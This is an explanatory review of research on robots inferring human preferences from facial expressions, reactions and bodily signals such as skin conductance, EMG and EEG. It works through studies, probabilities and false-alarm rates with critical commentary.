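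This study did not measure what the people in the videos felt. In the Scientific American article *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, Cowen said his team doesn't know what somebody is feeling from their facial movements and doesn't claim to infer it. Barrett objected that the raters all came from one region (they were English speakers in India) and had to choose from emotion words such as "anger" instead of descriptions such as "scowl". The network could therefore have learned the raters' beliefs about emotion. That objection applies to the labels more than to the main result, because if the network's only mistake was to attach the wrong word to a facial movement, that movement would still appear in similar situations around the world.

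The two sets of data are compatible because they measure different relationships. The studies that Durán and Fernández-Dols pooled compare faces with emotions, mostly in laboratories, and show that the expected face is usually absent. Cowen and colleagues compare faces with situations and show a widespread link between them. Their videos are also public, and people who know others will see them may express themselves more, as the judo fighters did in front of an audience.

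A kitchen robot that has just put down a glass can usually identify the situation without reading anyone's face. To infer preference from faces, it needs people who wanted the glass and people who wanted the mug to make different expressions in that same situation. Neither body of data tests whether they do, and expressions that vary with the situation might not vary with preference.

### How much a scowl tells a robot

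Bayes' rule shows which missing number matters most. Suppose that 10% of the people to whom the robot hands something are annoyed. The table gives the probability that a person is annoyed, given that the robot sees them scowl. It uses both of Barrett's estimates for anger, assuming annoyance works the same way, and a range of guesses for how often people scowl when they aren't annoyed.

| How often people scowl when not annoyed | If annoyed people scowl 25% of the time | If annoyed people scowl 35% of the time |
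|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 80% |
| 5% | 36% | 44% |
| 15% | 16% | 21% |
| 25% | 10% | 13% |

Switching between Barrett's two estimates changes the answer by only a few percentage points across a row, but down a column the answer falls from strong evidence of annoyance to little or none. A scowl is weak evidence because it has many other causes, and these are common in a kitchen, where people chop onions and squint at recipes. Low reliability alone doesn't make a scowl useless, since an expression with only one cause would be excellent evidence even if most annoyed people never made it.

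The absence of a scowl is even weaker evidence. If annoyed people scowl 25% of the time and others scowl 5% of the time, not seeing a scowl lowers the probability of annoyance only from 10% to 8%. A robot that took a neutral face as approval would overlook most of the people it annoyed.

Watching someone for longer helps less than it seems to, because a camera that takes 30 pictures a second records the same scowl many times. If people who aren't annoyed scowl 15% of the time, and the software treats ten pictures in a row as independent evidence, its estimate of the probability of annoyance rises from 10% to 95% in a third of a second. But someone squinting at a recipe will squint in all ten pictures, so the later ones add almost no evidence.

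The robot could do better by learning how often this person scowls during each task. If they always scowl when chopping, a scowl when the glass arrives is stronger evidence of annoyance than one over the chopping board. To learn this, the robot would need many examples where other evidence showed that the person wasn't annoyed. For some purposes, posture may be more useful than the face, as it was in Mohsen and Safa's detector of people who want to interact.

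### Models that interpret a whole scene

Multimodal models process video, sound and text together, so they can use context that systems in 2009 lacked. In principle, they can relate the flat "fine" to the glass on the table and to the person's earlier remark about always drinking tea from a mug.

Tests published in 2025 suggested that AI models were still far behind people at interpreting social behavior. Hengzhi Li and colleagues introduced MimeQA, a set of questions about videos of mime, where the performers convey everything through movement. People answered 86% of the questions correctly, while leading video models mostly scored between 20% and 30%. The models often failed to recognize the imaginary objects and relied too much on the wording of the question. At Johns Hopkins University, Kathy Garcia, Leyla Isik and colleagues had people watch three-second clips and rate features of the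 social interaction in them. They then tested how well more than 350 language, image and video models could predict those ratings. The people mostly agreed with one another, and no model matched them on every feature.

Developers have since replaced the leading models from early 2025 several times, so these scores are a poor guide to what a robot built in late 2026 could do. How the tests define success is a more lasting limitation. In the Johns Hopkins study, a model does well if it agrees with human viewers, so a perfect score would mean that it interprets a short clip as well as an attentive stranger does. Agreement among viewers is a sensible standard for mime, because the performer wants everyone to understand. It is less reliable when someone says "fine" to hide what they think, because the viewers can all agree and still be wrong.

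### Annoyed about what?

Even if all of this works and the robot detects the person's annoyance with certainty, it still has to infer what they would prefer. They may have wanted the mug, been happy with the glass but disliked how fast the arm moved, wanted to fetch the glass themselves, or just remembered an unpaid bill. If these four causes are equally common, swapping the glass for the mug would be right one time in four, and otherwise it might annoy the person further.

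The later survey by Vinciarelli and colleagues describes an attitude as a set of beliefs, evaluations, emotions and tendencies to act that shapes a person's preferences and is shaped by them. Many different preferences can produce the same attitude at a given moment. A robot can infer from a scowl that something is wrong but not which alternative would be right, whereas it can infer both from "I'd rather have the mug." To guess the cause of the scowl, the robot also needs evidence from outside the face, such as what it was doing just before.

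A robot can correctly identify an emotion and its cause and still choose the wrong response. Suppose someone who wants to cut down on coffee asks the robot not to make them any after lunch. At three o'clock they ask for one anyway, and they scowl when the robot reminds them of what they said. Even if the robot correctly attributes the scowl to its reminder, pouring the coffee may be the wrong response, because the person may be glad the next morning that they went without it.

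## Learning from people's reactions to a robot

A robot can learn from a scowl without naming the emotion behind it. It can record what it was doing whenever the person scowled, and estimate how often scowls follow actions the person wanted and how often they follow actions the person didn't want. The observation model needs only those two rates, so it doesn't have to represent annoyance. *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (Bremers, Pabst and colleagues, 2023) gives similar advice, recommending that researchers look for correlations between social cues and robot failures instead of trying to derive a meaning from each cue.

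To learn how people's reactions relate to its performance, a robot needs examples labelled with whether it did well. Researchers have obtained these labels by defining success in advance, having people press keys, and asking people afterwards which behaviour they preferred.

### Reading rewards from faces

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed 17 people, mostly computer science students, as each watched three rounds of a simulated taxi moving on a grid of 64 squares. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. Participants' pay rose and fell with the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to want it to do well. The researchers said only that they were recording reactions for research, and didn't ask anyone to teach the taxi. To provoke reactions,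 they had the taxi choose at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, and sometimes switch targets halfway.

Software reduced the videos to head movements and facial action units. A neural network then used a short stretch of this record around each event to estimate the probability that the event was worth +6, −1 or −5. The network received no information about what the taxi had done, so the same network can be tried on a different task, but it lacks the context that helps people tell one smile from another.

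Bayes' rule turns these estimates into a belief about what each object is worth. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three objects, and each starts with a probability of one sixth. Suppose the taxi hits a roadblock, and the network gives +6 a probability of 0.2 and the two losses 0.4 each. The combined probability of the two assignments in which roadblocks are worth +6 then falls from 0.33 to 0.2. After three such reactions it is about 0.06, if the reactions are independent.

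Before relying on a network, the six researchers tried the task themselves. They watched the participants' faces alongside a version of the game that disguised the objects, then ranked the objects from best to worst. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guessing. Their mean score was 0.21, or about 60% of object pairs in the right order. The best scored 0.57, or about 78%, and one did worse than chance. The faces evidently contained some information about the rewards, but most of the researchers found it hard to use.

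The network ranked the objects significantly better than chance on rounds it was not trained on, though these came from the same 17 people. Similar networks trained to predict whether each move was the best one available fitted the training examples but did no better than a constant guess on new ones.

In a live test with ten new people, the taxi updated its belief from each person's face and steered by the most probable assignment. In nine of the ten sessions it earned more than a taxi moving at random would, and in seven the belief ended up favouring an assignment that leads to the best behaviour. But the belief settled firmly in only three sessions. Because of the pandemic, the researchers ran these sessions in their own homes with unpaid friends, so the participants had less at stake than the original 17.

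Cui and colleagues then applied the network to a real robot arm that was supposed to put only cans into a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original participants each watched seven of eight short movements. The researchers averaged the network's score for how positive each face looked over the whole movement, and then over all the viewers. The resulting ranking of the movements agreed well with the true one (τ = 0.70). This is encouraging, since the network had been trained only on reactions to a cartoon taxi. But it had been trained on these same people's faces, and the researchers could average several viewers' reactions to each movement, whereas a robot in a kitchen usually has one person to watch.

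### Predicting key presses from the face

A person's own judgement can also serve as the label. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, invited visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam to train a character in a version of the video game Super Mario. They used TAMER, a method where a trainer presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The character learned to predict the feedback for each action and always took the action with the best predicted feedback. The study involved 561 visitors aged 6 to 72, and the researchers kept data from 498 of them. Cameras filmed everyone's face, but only the key presses trained the character.

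The researchers cut a two-second clip around each of about 207,000 key presses and trained a network to tell from the clip which key the person had pressed. They tested it on people whose faces it had not seen. They also varied the situation, by telling some visitors that their facial expressions would help train the character and by showing some a leaderboard with the scores of their family or friends:

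| What visitors had | Key presses predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Keys only | 66% |
| Keys, and told to use their faces | 70% |
| Keys and a leaderboard | 73% |
| Keys, a leaderboard, and told to use their faces | 78% |

Guessing would be right about half the time. The 78% figure comes from people who knew the camera mattered, and Li and colleagues found that such people exaggerated their expressions. For a robot meant to learn from reactions that people don't intend as teaching, the 66% figure is the better guide. If each reaction were independent evidence, a robot with 66% accuracy would need five matching reactions in a row to reach 95% confidence that an action was good or bad, while one with 78% accuracy would need three.

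Li and colleagues then used the recordings to check how well a character would learn if the network's guesses replaced the key presses. In the first three situations in the table, it did only a little better than with random feedback. In the fourth, it reached a game score of around 10, compared with around 20 if every guess had been right. Both scores are low, since finishing a level earns 100 points. When trained with the original key presses, the character recovered from a drop in performance partway through, but it did not recover when trained only on whether the feedback was positive or negative. The original feedback also had weights, so a system that estimates how strongly somebody approves might learn more than one that predicts only whether they approve or disapprove.

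The test also gave the network information that a real robot would lack, because each clip was centred on a key press, when the person was judging the character. Li and colleagues didn't attempt a live test, and they point out that a person might be smiling for many reasons unrelated to the character.

### Which action caused the frown?

The robot has often moved on to another action by the time a person frowns, so it has to work out which of its recent actions caused the frown. This problem is called *credit assignment*. In the taxi recordings, reactions were likely to begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. Reactions could begin before the event because viewers could see where the taxi was going.

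One solution is to look for reactions within a set window of video. Cui and colleagues used a computer search to find the best window, which started at the event and ended some time after it. A window works well if little else happens inside it, as in the taxi game, where several uneventful moves usually separated collisions. For the robot arm, the window was too short to cover a whole movement. Averaging over the entire movement avoided this problem, but left it unclear which part of the movement people had reacted to.

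TAMER divides the blame using a distribution of delays. If $f$ is the probability density of the delay between an action and the reaction to it, an action that took place between $b$ and $a$ seconds before the reaction receives the credit

$$c = \int_a^b f(x)\,dx$$

which is the probability that the reaction was a response to that action. For example, suppose each of a robot's actions takes one second, and people react during the same action with probability 0.3, during the next one with probability 0.6, and during the one after that with probability 0.1. On Monday the robot turns, takes a glass from the cupboard and shuts the door, and the person frowns as the door shuts. On Tuesday it shuts the cupboard door, turns to the counter and takes a glass from there, and the person frowns as it takes the glass.

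| Action | Credit on Monday | Credit on Tuesday | Average | Probability of being the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the glass | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Turning | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Shutting the door | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

TAMER would treat each credit as a share of a negative mark, so taking the glass gets the worst average over the two days, −0.45. The last column shows the result of Bayes' rule, assuming that one of the three actions caused both frowns and that all three were equally likely initially. This method multiplies each action's two credits and divides by the total of the three products. A robot that ignored the delay would attribute Monday's frown to the door and Tuesday's to the glass. Neither method could have done much to identify the cause if the robot had done the same things in the same order on both days, so some variety in its routine helps.

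*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) used simulated people and the same three probabilities to test how much delayed feedback harms learning. Immediate feedback, added to the reward for reaching the goal, helped a program learn its way through a maze. When the feedback was delayed, the program did about as well as one that received none. The paper's own method, which spread each piece of feedback over the last few steps, still learned faster even though it assumed that all three delays were equally likely, so the assumed distribution doesn't have to be exactly right.

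They also had a small robot car learn a physical maze from a person's face, counting a happy expression as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness as −1. The software got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, not counting happy expressions that had nothing to do with the car's driving. The car still learned, but it also received a reward for reaching the end of the maze, and its method gradually reduced the weight of the human feedback to zero. Errors matter less when feedback is only a hint about a goal that the programmers have already specified. A robot trying to learn whether someone wants a mug or a glass has no separate reward like this to learn from.

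A delay distribution that starts at zero also can't assign a reaction to something that hasn't happened yet. A person who winces as the gripper closes in on a fragile cup is reacting to the robot's next action, but a robot using this distribution will attribute the wince to the previous one.

### Predicting which helper people prefer

In *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) let participants decide what they wanted, whereas the researchers in the taxi study decided for them. They recruited 360 people online to play Space Invaders, a game of shooting down rows of descending enemies, alongside a second spaceship controlled by a program. They analysed data from 194 of them, excluding the rest because they withdrew, had poor internet connections or provided too little webcam video.

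Each person played two games. In one, the program's ship crossed over twice to help on the player's side while enemies remained on its own side. In the other, it came to help only after clearing its own side. After each game, players answered questions, including whether they liked the behaviour of the program's ship and whether they found it annoying. At the end, 116 people said they preferred the ship to clear its own side first, 50 preferred the other behaviour, and 28 had no preference.

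Candon and colleagues then tried to predict this final answer. They first used only the survey responses, then added 59 measurements of the player's gaze, head movements and facial action units from each game. They trained each classifier on 193 people and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every person. The score is F1 averaged over the three possible answers. Always answering "late" scored 0.25, and guessing at random with the same frequencies as the real answers scored 0.33.

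| Type of classifier | Survey | Survey and nonverbal data | Best with game or personal data as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Neural network | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Adding nonverbal data raised the score by 0.03 to 0.06 for three of the classifiers and lowered it by 0.03 for the fourth. Some of the gain may be luck, because each score is the best result from several ways of encoding the data, and the paper describes four ways of encoding the survey but twenty for the nonverbal measurements. If the researchers tried every combination, each score with nonverbal data is the best of 80 attempts, while each score from the survey alone is the best of four. However, they chose the classifiers' settings using only the survey data, which gave the survey-only scores an advantage.

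The survey is also a demanding baseline because it included people's answers about whether they liked each helper. These answers were the most informative data in the random forest that the researchers examined. A robot in a kitchen could see the person's face but would rarely have a completed questionnaire. The study doesn't report how well the nonverbal data alone predicted preferences, so it doesn't show how much a robot could learn from reactions when it can't ask.

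### Reactions as a sign that something went wrong

Detecting a mistake is easier than learning a preference, and can be useful even when it doesn't tell the robot what to do instead. Bremers and colleagues sort errors by who notices them, and see the best opportunity in those that people notice and the robot doesn't. For instance, a robot may place a glass where it planned and record a success, while a person stares because the glass belongs to a guest. By their definition, an error is an action "not as intended" and the people involved make the final judgment, so the robot can't determine from its own sensors whether it made one.

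ERR@HRI, a research competition first held in 2024, asks teams to detect failures in recordings of people interacting with robots. The first edition used conversations with a robotic coach, labelled for robot mistakes, user awkwardness and breakdowns in the interaction. The 2025 edition used 16 hours of conversation with robots that run on large language models, and it labelled robot errors separately from moments when the user seemed to want to correct the robot. This distinction is useful because some errors don't bother the user, while a robot that behaves as its designers intended can still be annoying.

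Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016), in *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes*, looked more closely at what people do when a robot gets something wrong. Eleven people taught a small humanoid robot to dance the Hokey Pokey, one limb at a time. The robot copied their movements but made a deliberate mistake, and some accidental ones as well. After each attempt it asked whether it had done the dance correctly. Two observers counted the participants' reactions without knowing in advance which would matter. The researchers couldn't reliably pin down the moment when someone noticed a mistake, so they counted everything that happened while the robot demonstrated the limb in question. These are the average counts per demonstration:

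| Reaction | Correct | With a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Frown | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Lowered eyebrows | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Head shake | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Glance away | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Smile | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Nod | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Smiles and nods were about twice as common when the robot made a mistake. The paper's discussion associates them with correct performance, which doesn't match these averages. If the robot makes a mistake in one demonstration out of ten, and we treat the counts as probabilities, a frown raises the probability of a mistake from 10% to 22%, a smile to 19%, and a head shake to 70%. With so few participants, though, one or two people could account for most of the head shakes.

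### Smiling at mistakes

Smiles were also a poor sign of approval in the taxi study. They made up a large share of the reactions but didn't correlate strongly with either good or bad events, while frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones. Cui and colleagues note that several earlier systems had treated every smile as positive feedback, and Arakawa and colleagues' car did too. If people smile because a robot's mistakes are funny, such a system will learn to repeat those mistakes.

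Looking at the order of events may remedy this. Some of Hayes and colleagues' participants seemed amused by the robot's first mistake and displeased by later ones. Others began to nod at each correct movement of a limb, but only after the robot had moved that limb incorrectly. They would have been less likely to nod if the robot had been right all along, so a model that processes each moment separately will miss part of the reason for the nod.

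Candon's (2026) dissertation, *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, presents REACT, a pair of datasets that record people's reactions to a robot over time together with their explicit evaluations of it. Using these recordings, her group reported in 2024 that the history of an interaction can influence how people react, and recommended that models take it into account. In the observation model, the probability of a smile then depends on both what the robot has just done and how often it has done it before.

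### When people react to something else, or not at all

The taxi's viewers were only watching, but a player in Space Invaders is also dodging bullets and may grimace because their own ship has been hit. Candon and colleagues tried to separate reactions to the other ship from reactions to the rest of the game by comparing players' faces when the other ship was on their side of the screen with their faces at other times. They also added records of the game, such as how many enemies each ship destroyed, which helped produce the best score in the table. A kitchen robot could likewise compare a person's face with how it usually looks during the same task, but if the robot brought a glass just as the pan boiled over, the person's reaction to the pan would mislead it.

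People also differ greatly in how visibly they react. Hayes and colleagues counted about 32 reactions per person on average, but one participant produced 77 and three produced hardly any, even while watching mistakes that they later reported. A robot could learn almost nothing about how it is doing from the still faces of these three. Cui and colleagues expect a network trained for a particular person to do better than a general one, but someone who rarely reacts will supply few examples to train it on.

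How much people react also depends on who they are with. Candon and colleagues cite earlier findings that people give a robot fewer nonverbal signals when no other people are present, and show fewer physiological signs of emotion in response to artificial agents than to humans. The museum visitors trained their characters in the same room as their friends and relatives, and were more expressive when they could see one another's scores. Someone alone in a kitchen with a robot, with no money or family pride at stake, may be much harder to read than the participants in these studies.

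People may also react less over time. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, report that people who train robots give feedback less often as training goes on and tend to give more praise than punishment. The museum visitors' key presses also dropped sharply after an initial increase. If facial reactions decline in the same way, a person who frowned at the glass in the first week but not in the fourth may have come to like it, or may have stopped expecting the robot to notice.

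The robot could find out by asking, as the dancing robot did after every attempt. The answers would also help it learn what a smile or a frown means for that person. But people's answers don't always match their expressions. One of Hayes and colleagues' participants frowned for several seconds, sighed, closed their eyes, looked away and frowned again, but said yes when the robot asked if it had done the dance correctly.

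## Heart, skin, muscle and brain signals

*Connecting Brains and Bodies* (Chanel and Mühl, 2015) gives two reasons to use bodily signals in the study of social interaction. The first is that they are harder to control than words or facial expressions. An annoyed person can say yes and, with some effort, keep a straight face, but it is much harder for them not to sweat. The second is that sensors can record these signals continuously, even from somebody who can't move their face.

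A *psychophysiological signal* is a measurement of a bodily process that researchers use as evidence about a mental state. The process can also change for other reasons. Climbing stairs, for example, raises the heart rate.

### What the sensors measure

The heart, the sweat glands and the pupils are under the control of the *autonomic nervous system*, which works largely without deliberate effort. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action, and its parasympathetic branch slows the body down at rest. These are the measures that robotics researchers use most, with approximate delays:

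| Signal | Bodily cause | Usual sensor | Delay | Common confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Both branches act on the heart's natural pacemaker | Electrodes on the chest, or a light sensor on a finger or wrist | One beat to several seconds | Movement, posture, caffeine |
| Heart rate variability | The parasympathetic branch varies its braking, largely in step with breathing | The same | Needs a minute or more of heartbeats | Breathing, talking, fitness |
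| Skin conductance | Sympathetic nerves make sweat glands in the palms and fingers fill | Two electrodes on the hand | 1 to 3 seconds to begin, and longer to fade | Heat, hand movement, mental effort |
| Pupil size | Two muscles widen and narrow the iris | A camera aimed at the eye | Half a second to 2 seconds | Light, focusing distance, mental effort |

Heart rate variability is how much the time between heartbeats varies. If the gaps between five heartbeats are 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds, the average gap is 820 milliseconds, or 73 beats per minute. Each gap differs from the next by 50, 60 and 50 milliseconds. A common measure of variability is the square root of the average squared difference, which here is 54 milliseconds. It tends to fall under stress, but it also changes when somebody starts talking.

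The delays make it harder to tell which action caused a response than it is with frowns. If a robot hands over a glass and shuts the cupboard door two seconds later, the skin's response to the glass may begin just as the door shuts. The confounds are also hard to avoid in ordinary work. In *Human Emotion Estimation through Physiological Data with Neural Networks*, Gallardo, Savur and colleagues (2024) had people assemble parts alongside a robot arm. They asked participants to move the hand with the skin sensor as little as possible, because movement distorts the signal in a way that software can't remove. Someone who is cooking can't keep a hand that still, and their pupils will also narrow whenever they look from a dark cupboard to the window.

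### Arousal without its object

*Arousal* is how activated a person is, and *valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant the state is. Fear and delight are both high in arousal but opposite in valence. Most of the signals in the table follow arousal more closely than valence. Skin conductance, for example, rises with the arousal people report, but Chanel and Mühl note that researchers have also linked it to mental effort. A person whose palms sweat as the robot arrives with a glass may be startled by the arm, delighted by the service or adding up a shopping bill.

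Kulić and Croft (2007), in *Affective state estimation for human-robot interaction*, tried to estimate people's arousal and valence while a robot arm moved near them. They tested 36 people with movements from an ordinary planning program and from one designed to reduce the force of any collision. Sensors measured heart rate, sweating (through skin conductance) and the contraction of a facial muscle, and participants reported their response to each movement. Kulić and Croft then trained a *hidden Markov model*, which assumes that an unobserved state changes over time and makes certain signals more likely at each moment. Such a model can use the shape of a response, such as the quick rise and slow decay of skin conductance, which a single reading doesn't capture. According to Gallardo and colleagues, the trained model estimated arousal and valence better than an earlier system of hand-written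 rules.

The earlier rule-based system needed a lot of improvement. Zoghbi, Kulić, Croft and Mike Van der Loos tested it on 26 people in *Evaluation of Affective State Estimations using an On-Line Reporting Device* (2009). Each person sat facing a robot arm that reached towards them from the side or the front, at medium or high speed. They held a modified joystick, which they pushed forward if the experience was pleasant, pulled back if it was unpleasant, and squeezed harder the more aroused they felt.

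People reported more arousal and less pleasant feelings when the robot arm moved fast. The system's estimates of arousal also rose slightly with speed, but the correlation between estimated and reported arousal was only 0.037. If both follow a bell curve, a person whose estimated arousal is above average has about a 51% chance of reporting above-average arousal. The correlation may be low partly because people reported their feelings with a joystick, which they can forget to squeeze when startled. However, the joystick readings agreed moderately well with a questionnaire after each movement.

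The signals were worse for measuring valence, or how pleasant a reaction was. The facial muscle that lowers the brow stayed mostly at its resting level, and heart and skin signals didn't differ between pleasant and unpleasant reactions, so Zoghbi and colleagues didn't analyse valence further. One man reported strong anxiety, agitation and surprise on the questionnaire but positive feelings on the joystick. When they asked him why, he said he had enjoyed being surprised. A robot that slowed down whenever it detected arousal would have made the interaction less fun for him. A woman who had said beforehand that she really liked robots was visibly startled but reported feeling calm.

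Gallardo and colleagues tested how much personal calibration helps. They trained a neural network on 15 measures of heart, skin and pupils from 28 people, who had rated their surprise, anxiety, boredom, calmness and comfort after assembling each part. They then adjusted the network for each of four other people, using that person's first five sessions, and predicted the ratings in the last three. For three of the four, the person's own average rating from the earlier sessions was the best predictor of most of the emotions. These people's feelings didn't vary much, which made the average hard to improve on. The fourth person's feelings varied more, and the adjusted network predicted that person's anxiety and comfort best, by one of the two measures of error. A household robot would have the same problem, because people's feelings about being handed a glass hardly change on most days.

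Even a perfect measure of arousal would not show what a person is reacting to, just as a scowl does not. If someone's pulse jumps as the glass arrives, they may have just remembered a pan on the stove.

### Whether each emotion has its own bodily pattern

A combination of signals may identify an emotion even when each signal alone is ambiguous. For example, fear and anger might both raise the pulse, but fear might cool the fingers while anger warms them. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls this idea a "fingerprints hypothesis", in which instances of fear may differ from one another but share a pattern that identifies them as fear. Proponents explain the variation much as defenders of the basic emotions explain missing facial expressions, and add that intense emotion is hard to provoke in a laboratory.

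In 2018, Erika Siegel and her colleagues pooled 202 studies that had provoked emotions in healthy adults and measured their autonomic responses. Many of the measures rose during emotion, but the pattern of increases did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and responses varied a good deal within each emotion. Better sensors or stronger feelings might still reveal a distinct pattern for each emotion, but a kitchen robot will have worse sensors than a laboratory and will mostly deal with mild feelings.

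Some findings point the other way. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* used short films to provoke five emotions and found that certain bodily states occurred more often during some films than others. The participants, all healthy older adults, saw the films in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the differences. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* associates skin conductance and pupil size with arousal, but heart rate with valence. When people sit still and look at pictures, their hearts tend to slow slightly more for unpleasant ones, but walking across a room easily masks this effect.

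### A pulse response as a reward for driving

A machine can also learn which situations raise people's arousal. *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) used this idea to train a simulated car. Four licensed drivers each steered through a virtual maze of walls and ramps for about 20 minutes with a light sensor on one index finger. When a person is startled or anxious, the body diverts blood from the fingers, and each pulse wave becomes smaller. In one recording, the waves began to shrink before the driver hit a wall.

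The researchers scaled the size of each driver's pulse waves from 0 to 1 and trained a neural network to predict that size from the view through the windscreen. On the last quarter of each drive, which the network had not seen, its typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19. The error of random guesses was 0.21 higher on average, but this is a weak comparison because always guessing the driver's average would also beat them. More convincingly, the network predicted small pulse waves for views of tight turns and nearby walls.

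The car then learned by trial and error from a combined reward:

$$\hat r = \lambda r + (1-\lambda)\,\tilde r$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, such as the car's speed, and $\tilde r$ is the predicted size of the pulse wave, which is larger when the scene is less stressful. The number $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The network computes $\tilde r$ from the image, so no human needs to be present at this stage.

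Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parked car gets a speed reward of 0 and a pulse reward of 0.9, while a moving car gets 1 and 0.7. At $\lambda = 0.25$, moving earns 0.25 + 0.525 = 0.775 and parking earns 0.675, so the car drives. At $\lambda = 0.1$, moving earns 0.73 and parking earns 0.81, so the car stays parked. Similarly, in the experiment, the car soon learned to avoid collisions when $\lambda$ was low, but it did so by hardly moving.

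McDuff and Kapoor gave the car three tasks (keeping up its speed, travelling far from the start and reaching a goal) and averaged ten training runs for each setting. Middle values worked best, and with a suitable balance of the two rewards the car learned faster than with the task reward alone. When they started with only the pulse reward and reduced its share with each attempt, the car learned especially quickly not to crash. The predicted pulse was useful because it changed continuously, whereas the collision penalty came only after the car hit something.

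To test whether the network had only learned to measure the distance to the nearest wall, the researchers replaced the pulse reward with a reward for that exact distance, and the car did worse. They think the network also captured dangers such as turning too fast and rolling over. Their main results came from the model of a single driver, although they report similar data for the other drivers.

The method links each pulse wave to a picture of what the driver saw, to identify what caused the arousal. It cannot tell whether the arousal was pleasant or unpleasant, and it worked in the maze only because the arousing things there were mostly dangers. On an open road, the same drivers' pulse waves might shrink on a fast bend they were enjoying, and the car would learn to avoid the bend. The method would make the same error with the man who liked being surprised by the robot arm.

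### Muscles before they move

Muscle signals have a more definite meaning, because a given muscle can only do a few things. *Electromyography* (EMG) records the small voltages that muscle fibres produce when nerves activate them, usually through electrodes on the skin. The muscle produces force between a few hundredths and about a tenth of a second after the electrical activity. Lagomarsino and colleagues write that a robot can use this delay to assist in advance if it combines EMG with force measurements and vision.

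A program usually takes the absolute value of the muscle's voltage, averages it over a short window and compares the result with the person's strongest contraction. With electrodes around the forearm, it can classify the pattern across several muscles, which differs between opening the hand wide to grasp the body of a mug and hooking a finger through the handle. However, averaging delays the result, and a window of a tenth of a second can use up much of the time between the signal and the movement.

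A robot arm moving at half a metre per second travels at most 5 cm in that lead time. This is too short a distance to help with fetching anything, and a glance at the mug gives much earlier notice. The lead time is valuable for a machine already in contact with the person, such as a powered brace that supports the elbow, because a brace that responds only after the elbow moves will resist the movement before helping it.

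EMG reveals an action that the body has prepared, but not the full intent behind it. Someone may tense their arm to lift a pan, to hold it still or to brace because the robot is coming too close. In all three cases, the electrodes would detect activity in many of the same muscles. If the robot mistakes bracing for the start of a lift and pushes upwards, it will give the person a reason to brace harder.

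### How the brain responds to an error

Brain signals could in principle give a robot more useful information, since the brain is where the person judges what the robot did. *Electroencephalography*, or EEG, measures voltages between electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of very many neurons, blurred by the skull. The voltages are millionths of a volt, and blinking or clenching the jaw produces larger voltages than the brain does. Lagomarsino and colleagues report that, because of this noise, robotics researchers have mostly used EEG to monitor general states such as attention.

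The *error-related potential*, a more specific signal, is a brief change in the brain's electrical activity after a person makes or sees an error. When people press a wrong key, a negative wave peaks within about a tenth of a second. When they watch a machine make a mistake, the response comes later. Typically, a negative wave appears about a quarter of a second after the mistake becomes visible, and a positive wave follows soon after.

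Researchers discovered these waves by averaging many recordings. Suppose the wave is 5 microvolts high and unrelated brain activity varies by 20 microvolts between recordings, enough to hide the wave in any single one. If researchers line up 100 recordings at the moment of the error and average them, the wave stays 5 microvolts high, but the variation from unrelated activity shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{100}$ to 2 microvolts, so the wave stands out.

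A robot can't bring someone the wrong glass a hundred times to find out whether it was wrong, so it has to classify each response on its own. A typical *single-trial* classifier takes the voltages from several electrodes at several moments after the robot's action and adds them up with weights that it learned from labelled examples:

$$s = \sum_{e}\sum_{t} w_{e,t}\, v_{e,t}$$

where $v_{e,t}$ is the voltage at electrode $e$ and time $t$. If the score $s$ exceeds a threshold, the program reports an error. With the numbers above, a single voltage would classify only 55% of actions correctly. It would take about 46 such readings, each with its own independent noise, to reach 80%. Neighbouring electrodes share much of their noise, so adding more of them helps less than this calculation implies.

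In 2017, Andres Salazar-Gomez and colleagues at MIT and Boston University used the brain's error response to correct a robot while it worked. Volunteers with no special training wore an EEG cap and watched a two-armed robot called Baxter choose between two options, for example when sorting paint cans and reels of wire into bins. If the computer detected an error response, the robot switched to the other option. When the computer misjudged a response, so that the robot did the wrong thing, the volunteer's brain often produced a second error response. Including these second responses in later analysis greatly improved the classification. The team hoped accuracy would exceed 90% once the robot could use them in real time. In another study, cited by Gallardo and colleagues, a classifier detected a robot's incorrect actions with 69.0% accuracy.

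### When most of the alarms are false

Figures like these look better than they are, because useful robots rarely make mistakes. Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct actions, on a robot that errs 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 actions:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 errors | 40 | 10 |
| 950 correct actions | 190 | 760 |

Only 40 of the 230 alarms are right, or about 17%. If the robot has two options and switches after every alarm, it will correct 40 mistakes and undo 190 correct choices. It will then be wrong 200 times in 1,000, four times as often as without the cap. With this detector, switching reduces errors only if the robot was already wrong more than 20% of the time.

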